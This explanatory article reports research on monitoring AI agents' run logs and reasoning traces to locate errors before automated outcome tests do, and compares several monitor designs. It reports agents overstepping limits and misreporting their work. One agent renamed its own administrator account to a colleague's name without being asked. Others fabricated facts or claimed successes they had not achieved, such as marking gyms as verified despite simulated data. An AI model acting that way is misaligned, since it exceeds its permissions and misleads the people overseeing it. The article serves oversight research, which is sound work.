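# Reading AI agents' reasoning to catch errors before automated tests do

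## Agent runs, reasoning traces and automated checks

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser, a command line or a chat account. It works through a task by choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again, sometimes for hundreds of steps, while the surrounding software keeps a log. Developers mostly judge the work by testing the end product. A person or a second model can also monitor the agent by reading the log, during the run or after it, to look for where the agent began to rely on something false. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published an introduction to monitoring in December 2026. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things that overseers may need to detect, along with unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies.

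### A message to the wrong colleague

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents in a simulated software firm. The firm has 175 tasks, internal websites for code, files and project management, and a chat service on which language models play the staff. In the benchmark's example task, the agent must ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then clone the repository (copy it to its own machine) and start a server. Amazon's model Nova Pro attempted this task, and the log of its attempt is public. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells the run step by step as an illustration, separately from the 95 failed runs it annotates.

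The agent started logged into the chat as an administrator. Its second browser action opened the user administration page. Seven actions later it had changed the name and username of its own account to "Alex Turner", so the staff directory now listed two people of that name. It guessed one address for the repository and one for the company wiki, then ran two web searches, all without success. Then it opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote: "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL". After that, whenever the software prompted it to continue, it answered that it was waiting for Alex Turner, 81 times in all. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned, no server running and the account still under its false name.

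Xu and colleagues briefly mention the episode as a case of an agent inventing a shortcut, and say the agent renamed another user's account. Wang and colleagues read the released log as showing that the agent renamed its own account.

An automated test of the result can detect this failure only after the run is over, when it checks for a repository and a server and finds neither. It would return the same verdict if the agent had asked the right person and the server had then crashed. The test also doesn't check the staff directory, so the renamed account does not affect the verdict.

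The log held evidence of the problem much earlier. Wang and colleagues count 98 agent actions in the run. If each of the 81 waiting turns counts as one action, the agent sent the message at about the seventeenth action, and more than four-fifths of the run came afterwards. Two pages returned to the agent showed the problem. The directory listed two Alex Turners, and the conversation header showed Mike Chen's name above a message to Alex. A reader who compared the header with the greeting could have stepped in before the first waiting turn. The renaming came even earlier, and nothing in the task called for it.

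The example makes reading look somewhat more effective than it is, because anyone who knows how the run ended also knows which two lines matter. Someone reading the run live would have had to pick them out from everything else on those pages. A rule that halts an agent after some number of identical turns would also have ended the long wait without a reader. Wang and colleagues recommend such a rule, along with a check of the recipient's name and a ban on directory changes in a task that only needs to read the directory. Unlike the halting rule, though, a reader can find out the reason for the wait, and can do so before it starts.

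### What a run contains

A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the first step to the last; many papers call it a trajectory. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step into the agent's reasoning, the response or action it proposes, the action the software then carries out, and the observation the environment returns. An observation may be a file listing, an error message or the text of a web page. When the agent wrote to Mike Chen, the action was sending the message and the observation was the page that came back, including its header. An agent has a mistaken belief when it relies on a false claim about the task or the environment. In this run, the agent's later turns relied on the mistaken belief that it had asked Alex Turner its question.

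Wang and colleagues write a run as a sequence

x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, a₁, o₂, …, x_T

in which x is the state of the agent and its environment, a an action and o the observation that follows it. They describe the task by four things: a condition G that the outcome must meet, a set of invariants I that must hold along the way, a set 𝒜 of actions that the agent may take, and a budget B. The agent has completed the task if G is true of the final state x_T. It has completed the task within the rules only if, in addition, every single action belongs to 𝒜 and the invariants held. In the run above, G requires a cloned repository and a running server, and 𝒜 does not include changes to the staff directory.

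A test of the result evaluates G at x_T. A reader has the actions and observations from the whole sequence, plus any reasoning the agent wrote down, but has to infer the states. For example, the chat server's table of users was part of the state, and the directory page was one view of it. A reader who follows the run live has only the prefix, the part of the run up to the current step.

A monitor reads the record of an agent's run and judges whether something has gone wrong. It may be a person, but these records are long. Huo and colleagues put the record of a long task at more than a hundred thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), notes that developers now commonly use another language model to review the agent's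 actions, its reasoning or both. Small classifiers can also serve as monitors.

### Raw reasoning, summaries and explanations

The software records actions and observations directly. Reasoning is a more awkward kind of evidence, because several different things go by that name. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, sort them into four tiers by their distance from the model's computation:

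| Tier | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|
| I | Internal computation: the activations inside the network and the causal paths through them |
| II | The raw reasoning trace: the text that the model generates before its answer or action |
| III | A processed trace: a summary or filtered version that the provider releases in place of the raw text |
| IV | The explanation that an interface or report presents to the user |

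Each step down the table can lose something that a monitor needs. A provider's summary may drop hedges, changes of mind and self-corrections, and may make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. An explanation for users may differ even more from the original, since it is meant to be clear or persuasive. Suppose the raw trace at the message step had included this invented thought: "The header shows Mike Chen, but this might still be the right person, so it is worth a try." A summary could reduce this to "asked Alex for the repository address", and the user might see only "I have contacted Alex and am waiting for a reply". Both shortened versions are reasonable, but they omit the doubt that would have alerted a monitor.

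Li and colleagues argue that this loss between tiers occurs, but they don't measure it. Their experiments cover activations and raw traces from models with public weights, and they leave the gap between raw traces and summaries to later work. Published results still call for caution, because a monitor that did well on raw traces may do worse for a customer who receives only summaries. A raw trace is also not a transcript of the computation, and Li and colleagues separate whether anyone can see the reasoning from whether it reflects what produced the answer. This limitation hardly matters in the renamed-account run, since the two telling lines were both in observations.

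### How an outcome check works

An outcome check is an automated test of an agent's result. For programming tasks, it is usually a unit test, which runs one piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with the expected value. If the agent has to write a function that adds up the hours on a timesheet, a unit test might supply 3 and 4.5 and require 7.5. For questions, a program compares the agent's answer with a reference answer stored by the task's author. If the question is who directs finance at the simulated firm and the reference answer is "David Wong", a literal comparison passes "David Wong" and fails "Mr Wong".

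Xu and colleagues split each of their tasks into checkpoints and attach points to each one. One task, similar to the one in the example, asks the agent to set up a database called JanusGraph. A program awards one point if the repository is on the machine, three if the agent has built the software and two if the server responds. The partial score is then

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × S,

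where S is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that clones and builds but never gets the server running earns 4 of 6 points and scores 0.33. An agent that clones nothing and starts nothing scores zero, however close it came to the right address. Checkpoints give a finer verdict than a single pass or fail, but they say little about the cause when the first of them fails.

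Most of these evaluators are short Python functions. In 51 of the 175 tasks, a language model may also grade the work, as a fallback after a keyword search. Some evaluators inspect the agent's browsing history or sequence of actions, so outcome checks overlap somewhat with reading a run. The difference is that a check's author decides what to look for before the run begins. This makes the check easy to repeat and hard for an agent to sway with words, but it also limits the check to problems the author foresaw. Few authors would think to test for an agent renaming itself after a colleague, for example.

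Specifying the right answer for a test is itself hard, and software engineers call this the test oracle problem. Huo and colleagues consider it especially hard for agents, because the same request can have many acceptable responses, depending on the wording and on who is asking. An automated check will reject good work if its comparison is too strict and accept bad work if it is too loose. A run can also be a lucky pass, meeting every condition through a flawed process.

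### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing divide what most people call mistakes into faults, errors and failures. In Wang and colleagues' version for agents, a fault is a candidate cause of an error, an error is a deviation in the state, and a failure is a violation of what the system was supposed to deliver. In the renamed-account run, the fault was the agent's decision to alter the directory instead of searching it. The errors were a directory with two Alex Turners, a message in the wrong inbox and a false belief about who had received it. The failure was the missing repository and server. An error doesn't always lead to a failure. An agent that sends a malformed command, reads the error message and corrects the command has lost only a step. An agent that reaches a correct answer but discloses private data along the way has still failed on safety.

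A monitor also benefits from distinguishing the first error, the earliest step that commits the agent to something false or wrong, from the decisive error, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues trace the failure back to the renaming. But if someone had redirected the message to the real Alex Turner, the agent might have got the address it needed and finished the task under a false name. The message would then be the decisive error, though only a rerun with the message corrected could confirm this.

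A monitor can be given different jobs. Detection means judging that a run contains an error. Localisation means naming the step where the error occurred. Predicting failure means estimating from a partial run how likely it is to end badly, which does not require finding an error. After thirty identical waiting turns, a monitor could predict failure without having noticed Mike Chen's name. Success at one job does not carry over to the others. Wang and colleagues cite results on a collection of failed multi-agent runs, where the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

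### Recall, false alarms and AUROC

Most monitors give each run a score for how suspicious it looks, and their users choose a threshold above which a run gets a flag. Take ten runs, four of which failed because of an error, while the other six were sound and succeeded. A monitor scores them from 0 to 100:

| Run | What happened | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 92 |
| B | failed | 81 |
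| C | sound | 73 |
| D | failed | 64 |
| E | sound | 50 |
| F | sound | 41 |
| G | failed | 35 |
| H | sound | 28 |
| I | sound | 17 |
| J | sound | 9 |

Recall is the share of faulty runs that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags. At a threshold of 60, the monitor flags runs A, B, C and D. These include three of the four faulty runs, a recall of 75%, and one of the six sound runs, a false-alarm rate of 17%. At 30, it also flags the faulty run G, which raises recall to 100%, and the sound runs E and F, which raise the false-alarm rate to 50%. At 80, it raises no false alarms but misses half of the faulty runs.

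AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the monitor ranks runs, without using a threshold. It is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Four failures and six successes make 24 pairs. Runs A and B outscore all six successes, D outscores five and G outscores three, so the monitor orders 6 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 20 pairs correctly, and its AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scores would average an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would reach 1.

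A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be of little practical use when errors are rare, because AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Suppose the same monitor, with its threshold at 60, checks 1,000 runs, ten of them faulty. It will catch seven or eight of the faulty runs and raise about 165 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in twenty will point to a real error. Whether the flags are worth a reviewer's time depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

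None of these figures measures how early a monitor flags a run, either. A monitor that flagged the renamed-account run at the seventeenth action would have the same recall as one that flagged it at the ninety-fifth, though the second would have saved almost none of the 22 minutes. A live monitor's score therefore means little without a statement of how much of each run the monitor had read when it gave its verdict.

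## How mistaken beliefs enter a run and persist

A monitor can improve on an outcome check only if an error occurs some time before its symptom, which is the point where the failure shows in the result or the run ends. In the renamed-account run, most of the log came between the error and the symptom. Two 2026 studies measured this interval across many runs, one for coding agents working alone and one for agents working in teams. In both, the errors that caused the failures usually came early.

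### From decisive error to first visible sign

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a terminal. They collected runs by seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, using three kinds of agent software. Of 1,794 complete runs on 89 tasks, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for the runs, then two people read each run and decided the final labels.

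In each failed run they marked three steps:

- t_err is the step of the decisive error.
- t_lock is the point of lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course.
- t_obs is the first observable sign that something had gone wrong.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, it tried to find the repository and move into it. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent carried on as if it had worked, so t_err is 2. By step 6, it had started to lay out the site in the wrong directory, and the annotators set t_lock to 6. It then wrote page after page without any error message. At step 23, it tried to save the pages to the repository and the terminal printed "not a git repository", so t_obs is 23.

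A successful change of directory also prints nothing, so the blank output at step 2 did not contradict the agent's belief. A monitor comparing the two would have found no conflict, and could only have detected that the agent never checked which directory it was in.

Across the failed runs, the median t_err was step 7, the median t_lock about step 12 and the median t_obs about step 16. The median run lasted 27 steps. Zhao and colleagues also measured the gap between error and lock-in, the time left for a rescue, in each run. The median gap was one step, although the median t_err and median t_lock are about five steps apart, since the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. There was no gap in 39% of the failed runs, a gap of three steps or more in 44%, and a gap of more than ten steps in 239 runs.

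Lock-in also depends on the agent. Zhao and colleagues place it at the point after which they saw no recovery, but they do not claim that recovery was impossible. Someone who checked the website run at step 20 could have told the agent to move its pages into the repository. An outside reader may therefore have longer to correct a mistake than the agent did, provided the steps in between have not destroyed anything. But the live monitor that Zhao and colleagues tried rarely gave a warning before lock-in.

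### Evidence that agents had and did not use

Wang and colleagues also asked whether the logs of their 95 failed multi-agent runs already contained evidence against the errors. Of these runs, 88 come from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts to answer questions using web pages, files and code.

Their protocol is a document of about four pages, with 38 fields for each run. The annotator records the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, the type of fault, and the step at which the symptom appeared. Other fields record whether any observation or message before the symptom contradicted the error, and what the agents did with that evidence. The annotator must cite a particular place in the log for every step, so that someone else can check it.

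A separate instance of Claude annotated the runs, reading each in full and filling in the fields. Wang and colleagues give no figures on how far human annotators would agree with it, but they do compare its results with the human labels of the decisive error that came with Who&When, which Claude did not use. Claude chose the same step as the human label in 40 of the 88 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. Its choice was within one step of the human label in 52 runs.

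A choice earlier than the human label isn't necessarily a disagreement, because the protocol is meant to find the earliest fault and the human labels mark the decisive one. Usually the wrong assumption was already in a plan or a list of facts, and an agent acted on it at the decisive step. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 later choices by hand and found that in most of them, the agents had repaired the error marked by the human label and a different error caused the failure. The comparison reasonably supports the finding that faults enter early. It provides little evidence about whether the labels for the kind of fault are correct, and Wang and colleagues expect a human check would change some of those.

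In the Who&When runs, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and its symptom was 67% of the run. Because many of the runs are short, the median gap was only 5.5 steps. It was 18 steps for Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, and five for CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team for each question.

In 68 of the 95 runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the symptom appeared. In 32 of those, this evidence was already in the log when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. For example, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

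All 95 runs failed, so the sample leaves out every run in which agents used such evidence in time to succeed. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found error signals at similar rates in both, 74% and 72%. Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but did so before lock-in in only 37% of the failed runs. Part of this gap probably comes from the measure, because agents in successful runs had the whole run to respond, whereas lock-in in failed runs often came before the first visible sign. Agents often correct themselves; 71% of the successful runs included a recovery from at least one error.

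The 41 silent runs matter most for designing a monitor. The agents never mention the conflict in those runs, so a monitor that reads only their reasoning may find it consistent and pass it. To find the error, the monitor has to compare the agent's claims with what the environment returned. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader of the unused evidence could have caught the error in 70 of the 95 runs, more than any other safeguard they considered. They based this estimate on reading the logs and did not rerun the tasks with such a reader.

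### The main kinds of error

Zhao and colleagues sorted the decisive errors in their 1,184 failed runs by what caused them:

| Cause | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | The agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% |
| Knowledge gap | The agent lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Neglected specification | The agent ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
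| Capability limitation | The agent chose a reasonable strategy but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Environment blocker | An external obstacle stopped the agent | 8.8% |
| Misread output | The agent misinterpreted a command's output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Ignored signal | The agent continued despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% |
| Premature action | The agent acted before making basic checks | 3.7% |
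| Other | | 0.6% |

By one count, the agent had access to the information it needed in about 58% of the failures but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. The errors in this group are false premises, neglected specifications, misread outputs, ignored signals and premature actions. A monitor is more likely to catch these than errors caused by gaps in knowledge, because it may share those gaps with the agent.

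An agent can adopt a false belief in a single step. One Gemini run required a directory called /srv/shared. The agent began its command with "sudo", a program that runs other commands with administrator rights, and the terminal printed "sudo: not found". The program was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next command tried to create the directory without sudo and, if that worked, to create a user group with sudo. The terminal again printed that sudo was not found. The second half of the command would have run only if the first half had worked, so the agent did have permission to create the directory. The agent still wrote that it lacked permission, and it eventually built the shared directory in the wrong place.

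Fabrication means asserting a fact, a search result or a check for which no observation exists. It was the original fault in 26% of the runs that Wang and colleagues annotated. Some agents passed a tool a placeholder, such as YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY, and the tool reported success. Zhao and colleagues also found fabrication in 26% of their failed runs, but in 84% of those cases it began at or after lock-in, when the agent claimed a success it had not achieved. The results are compatible because Wang and colleagues counted invented facts that started a chain of errors, while Zhao and colleagues counted invented successes. The rate also depends heavily on the system, as fabrication started 39% of the CaptainAgent failures and 7% of the Magentic-One failures.

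In 11% of the runs in Wang and colleagues' sample, the errors began with a misread or dropped observation. The symptom appeared a median of 8.5 steps later, compared with five for fabrications. The 8.5-step figure comes from only ten misread observations, but a longer delay is plausible because a misreading, unlike a fabrication, is based on a real page or file.

The table classifies decisive errors by how they arose, and ignored signals account for only 4.1% of them. This is consistent with the 60 multi-agent runs in which an agent had contradicting evidence and did nothing about it, because in 36 of the 68 runs with such evidence, it arrived only after the fault had entered. Ignoring that late evidence could not have caused the error, but it helps to explain why the error lasted.

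An agent can also lose information that it once had right. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. Sometimes an instruction is still in the text the model can read but no longer affects what the agent does. In one example, a shopping agent filters for new goods and much later puts a refurbished item in the cart. In other cases, the software has cut or summarised earlier text to make room, as when an agent scrolling through a long list of programmers loses the figures at the top. A monitor may then need to read further back than the agent can. Sorting failures into these categories takes judgement. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs had a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

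### A directory taken for a file

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-4o had to simulate silicon atoms with a program called LAMMPS. The simulation needed a file of parameters for the forces between the atoms. The agent listed the contents of a folder called /potentials, and the tool returned four entries, including /potentials/SW, under the label "files", although all four were directories.

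The agent wrote in its next message that the folder contained "a file named SW", which probably held the parameters it wanted, and it put that path into its script. After three error messages and several rewrites, the simulation stopped because the program had lost track of all eight atoms. The agent suggested that it had heated the material too fast or not let it settle, and started adjusting those settings.

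The annotation of this run lists six hypotheses and no revisions. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the agent never gave up its belief about the file. Its written reasoning supports that conclusion, but its actions are less clear. By the time the atoms disappeared, the script pointed to /potentials/SW/Si.sw, a file inside the directory. The agent had evidently corrected the path without saying that it had been wrong, and the original mistake may have had nothing to do with the lost atoms. A monitor that read only the reasoning could have blamed a belief that no longer affected the script.

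The example also shows that comparing claims with observations can miss an error at first. The tool had labelled the directories as files, so the latest observation supported the mistaken belief. No evidence contradicted it until the script failed.

In another run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. A simulated spectrum for that compound showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but still gave the isopropyl ester as its final answer, reasoning that simulations can contain errors.

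These examples come from a study of more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, from routine simulations to the identification of unknown substances. Ríos-García and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, each with two kinds of agent software. For a sample of 626 runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the log into a graph. Its nodes are hypotheses, tests, pieces of evidence, judgements and commitments, and its links record, for example, that a piece of evidence contradicts a hypothesis or that one hypothesis revises another. The researchers then searched the graphs for set patterns:

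| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never revised a hypothesis | 71% |
| The agent collected some evidence and never used it | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |

These rates don't measure how often agents made errors. An agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise, but its run still counts towards the 71%. A single unused result is enough for a run to count towards the 68%, so agents that collect more evidence have more chances to leave some unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used tools the most, left evidence unused in 81% of its runs, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also revised a belief after a refutation in 41% of its runs, compared with 13% for GPT-OSS-120B.

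The annotation method could also inflate the rates. The model was instructed to omit uncertain links, and a result counts as unused, or a belief as unrevised, when a link is missing. Three experts reviewed the annotations of 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, which is good evidence for the links the model drew but weaker evidence for its omissions.

### Why errors persist

Some errors last because later steps build on them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. A step counted as a mistake only if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from every path that could still solve the task. The second condition guards against hindsight when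 annotators know how a run ended.

After the first mistake, agents went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs and never detected the error in 38.5%. Noticing errors more often did not mean recovering more often. Software-engineering agents seldom noticed their mistakes but often recovered, because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Computer-use agents noticed more often but stayed stuck. Overall, invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but most of them followed from an earlier error. The original errors were mainly in reasoning and planning, so a monitor that flags only failed commands will often flag a consequence rather than the original error.

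Rahman and colleagues also found that a step was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since a hard task can produce a string of independent mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues that comes closer to showing cause. Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong outputs into the record of the models' earlier work. The models' later accuracy fell.

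Better recovery can keep many long runs from failing, even when agents make errors just as often. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that uses invented probabilities. A run is either clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing. If contaminated runs never recover, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten do.

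Recovery fails when the agent changes its plan but keeps the false belief behind it. Agents responded to trouble in 34 of the 95 multi-agent runs, usually by retrying or replanning. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but relied on the same false belief, and the agents soon got stuck in a variation of the same loop.

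Messages in an agent's log can make a wrong value look correct. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, used tasks in which an agent fills the gaps in a plan, such as the meals for a week. In 393 of the 1,074 tasks that agents declared finished, the plan held a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation was accurate, but it showed only that the tool had stored the value. A monitor that treats such messages as proof of success will miss the error too.

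Pakhomov and colleagues then tested the log's effect. They froze runs two-thirds of the way through a task, after the agent had stored a wrong value, and had another model continue. With the log untouched, the new model got 50% of the next few values right. When they rewrote the log to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, the figure fell to 44%. Adding a truthful note about the error raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful information. Rewriting the log reduced accuracy only slightly, but the result means that deleting a mistake from the record can be worse than leaving it visible.

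Many agents also keep written notes, and a false claim can stay in them after the environment has contradicted it. *KEEPER* (2026), a paper on agents' written memory, follows two such claims through one run. The agent wrote in its notes that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The next observation contradicted both claims. The agent corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through further updates, even though it repeatedly observed that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and dropped out of the notes without being corrected. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again. A monitor therefore can't assume that a belief that has disappeared from the notes was corrected, or that a corrected belief will stay corrected.

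An agent's notes can carry an error from one run into the next. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents spent up to 30 hours exploring and wrote what they learned into memory files. Some of them then performed worse than agents with no experience. One had recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this belief from the file, the agent built taller towers. In a run that starts with such a file, the false belief is present from the first step, and the run's log may not show a monitor where it came from.

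## How a monitor reads a trace and locates an error

Most monitors researchers have built to diagnose agent runs are general-purpose language models given a long prompt. The monitor receives the record of a run and a definition of error, and returns a step number with a reason for choosing that step. Designs differ in how much of the run the model reads at once and in what the surrounding software prepares before the model judges the run.

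### Inputs, definitions and verdicts

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prints its monitor's prompts in full. Software fills in the task, the expected type of answer, the agents and their roles, their final answer, an index of which agent took which step, and the text of the steps. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also gives its monitor formal descriptions of the agent's tools and, where one exists, the policy the agent had to follow. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), which covers coding agents, adds the test that the agent's code failed and the error message. As Huo and colleagues point out, raw agent logs are flat text with no common standard, so AgentRx first converts each one into a shared format with numbered steps.

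The prompt must also define what counts as an error, and the definition can change the right answer. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, look for every error in a run, including faulty formatting. Wang, Xie and Huo look only for the earliest decisive error. Under their guideline, a step is an error if the agent has settled on a flawed direction, but not if it is still weighing several hypotheses, even if some are wrong. Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure that the agent never recovers from.

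One run from Who&When, the collection of failed multi-agent runs described earlier, has two different labels for this reason. The agents had to download a paper and search it. The original label is step 3, where the web-browsing agent could not access the documents. Barke and colleagues chose step 33. By then the coordinating agent had handed the job to a file-handling agent, which downloaded the paper and later tried to open a file that did not exist. A monitor that answered "step 3" would match only the original label. Both answers are defensible, since a successful download at step 3 might also have prevented the failure.

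To check a step, the monitor must pick out a claim and look for its source. AgentRx includes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each kind of error. For invented information, the questions are whether the model can point to the exact claim, whether the claim is absent from all the evidence available up to that step, and whether the agent relied on it. In the renamed-account run, the claim would be that the agent had asked Alex Turner. Strictly, this was a misreading, because the conversation header contradicted the claim. For misreadings, the questions are whether the agent's reasoning contradicts a tool's output or leaves out a crucial part of it.

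The FALAT prompts call for similar details at each suspicious step: the exact values used, where they came from, whether the data were complete, and what the agent assumed. They also list warning signs, such as a list cut off at "showing N of M", placeholder values treated as real data, and an agent that "confirms" a result by restating it.

FALAT gives its final answer as a structured record containing the decisive step, the responsible agent, a type of mistake from a fixed list, a short description, and a confidence rating of low, moderate or high. It also gives nearby steps a suspicion score between 0 and 1, with arguments for and against each. Rafi and colleagues do not report how often the high-confidence answers were right, so users have no basis for treating the confidence ratings as probabilities. A monitor can also identify the right step but explain the error incorrectly. With Gemini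 3.1 Pro as its model, TrajAudit named the exact step in 55.9% of runs, but its explanation matched the annotators' in only 45.9%.

### Reading the whole run, step by step or by halves

Who&When tests three ways of having a model locate the error in a run. In whole-run reading, the model receives the entire run at once and names a step. In step-by-step reading, it receives the steps in order and judges after each one whether the error has occurred. In binary search, it chooses which half of the run contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

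Step-by-step checking began in mathematics, where researchers trained step-level reward models to score each line of a worked solution as well as, or instead of, its final answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites this as related work. A line of algebra usually follows from the lines above it, so a checker can often judge it immediately. But an agent's step also depends on the state of a website or a file system, and evidence that the step was wrong may appear only later.

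Token use differs considerably between the methods. Wang, Xie and Huo collected RootSE, a set of 102 failed coding runs that average about 52 steps and 288,000 characters each, or very roughly 72,000 tokens. Whole-run reading needs one pass over that text. Binary search needs about two passes if each round covers only the part still in question, because the whole, a half, a quarter and so on add up to two. Wang, Xie and Huo measured 169,000 tokens per run for binary search and 306,000 for step-by-step reading.

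The table gives the accuracy of each strategy. Deng and colleagues ran the Who&When tests with the model GLM-5.2, and Wang, Xie and Huo ran the RootSE tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Strategy | Who&When, exact step | Who&When, within one step | Who&When, right agent | RootSE, exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 17.9% | 46.7% | 62.5% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 46.7% | 22.6% |
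| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 54.9% | 11.8% |

On Who&When, whole-run reading found the right agent more often than any other method tested, but the exact step least often. More than a quarter of its answers were off by exactly one step, which may be close enough for a developer who wants to know where to start reading. The length of the logs is a bigger problem. The software-engineering logs in TRAIL average about 617,000 GPT-4.1 tokens, and three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025 could not accept them as input.

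A step-by-step monitor has to judge each step without seeing the later ones. It may flag a harmless oddity and stop there, or accept a wrong assumption that looked reasonable at the time. Its explanations also matched the annotators' less often, in 14.7% of RootSE runs compared with 42.4% for whole-run reading, perhaps because the model never considers the run as a whole.

Binary search cannot recover from a wrong choice, because the model never revisits a half it has discarded. A mistake in the first choice can do the most damage, since that choice covers the most text. The method also produces only a series of halves, without an explanation.

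The best strategy depends on the model. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared all three strategies on the shorter Who&When runs. Binary search was the most accurate with GPT-4o, at 22.2%, and the least accurate with the small model Qwen3.5-9B, at 2.7%.

TrajAudit reads more selectively. A model first looks at the failed test and its error message and guesses which phase of the work went wrong. Software then hides every observation that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "exception" or "fail". An investigating model reads what remains and can open any hidden observation. On average, the filter hid the observations of 94.6% of steps, and the investigating model opened about a fifth of those. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method found the exact step in 52.0% of RootSE runs and used 138,000 tokens per run. Accuracy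 fell to 34.3% without the initial guess and to 38.2% without the filter.

The filter can miss observations that contain no alarming word, such as blank output after a failed change of directory or a staff directory with two Alex Turners. The investigator can open such observations, but it first needs a reason to do so.

### Checking each step against constraints

AgentRx breaks the judgement into many small checks and gives the results to a model that makes the final decision. It generates two sets of constraints. Global constraints come from the tool descriptions and any policy document, and apply to the whole run. Dynamic constraints come from the task and the steps so far, so they can require a later statement to agree with an earlier tool result.

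Each constraint C has a guard, which determines whether it applies at a given step, and an assertion, which must hold if it does. At step k, the software computes

- skip, if the guard is 0;
- satisfied or violated, with supporting evidence e, if the guard is 1.

Ordinary code can check some assertions, for example that a required field is present or that two numbers are equal. A language model checks those that need interpretation.

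In one of Barke and colleagues' examples, a shopping assistant calls the GET_PRODUCT_DETAILS tool and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx generates a constraint that the stated number must match the tool's response. It then counts the available options, finds a different number and records a violation, along with the part of the run that contradicts the assistant. The agents in the previous section often failed to compare their claims with their observations in this way.

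Each violation is logged as an entry (k, C, e), which records the step, the constraint and the evidence. The final model reads the log with the run and the checklist, and picks the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. It may disregard a logged violation, because the constraint can be irrelevant or badly written.

Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs labelled by hand. The table compares GPT-5 judging alone with GPT-5 reading the violation log, without the checklist. Each result is an average over three repetitions.

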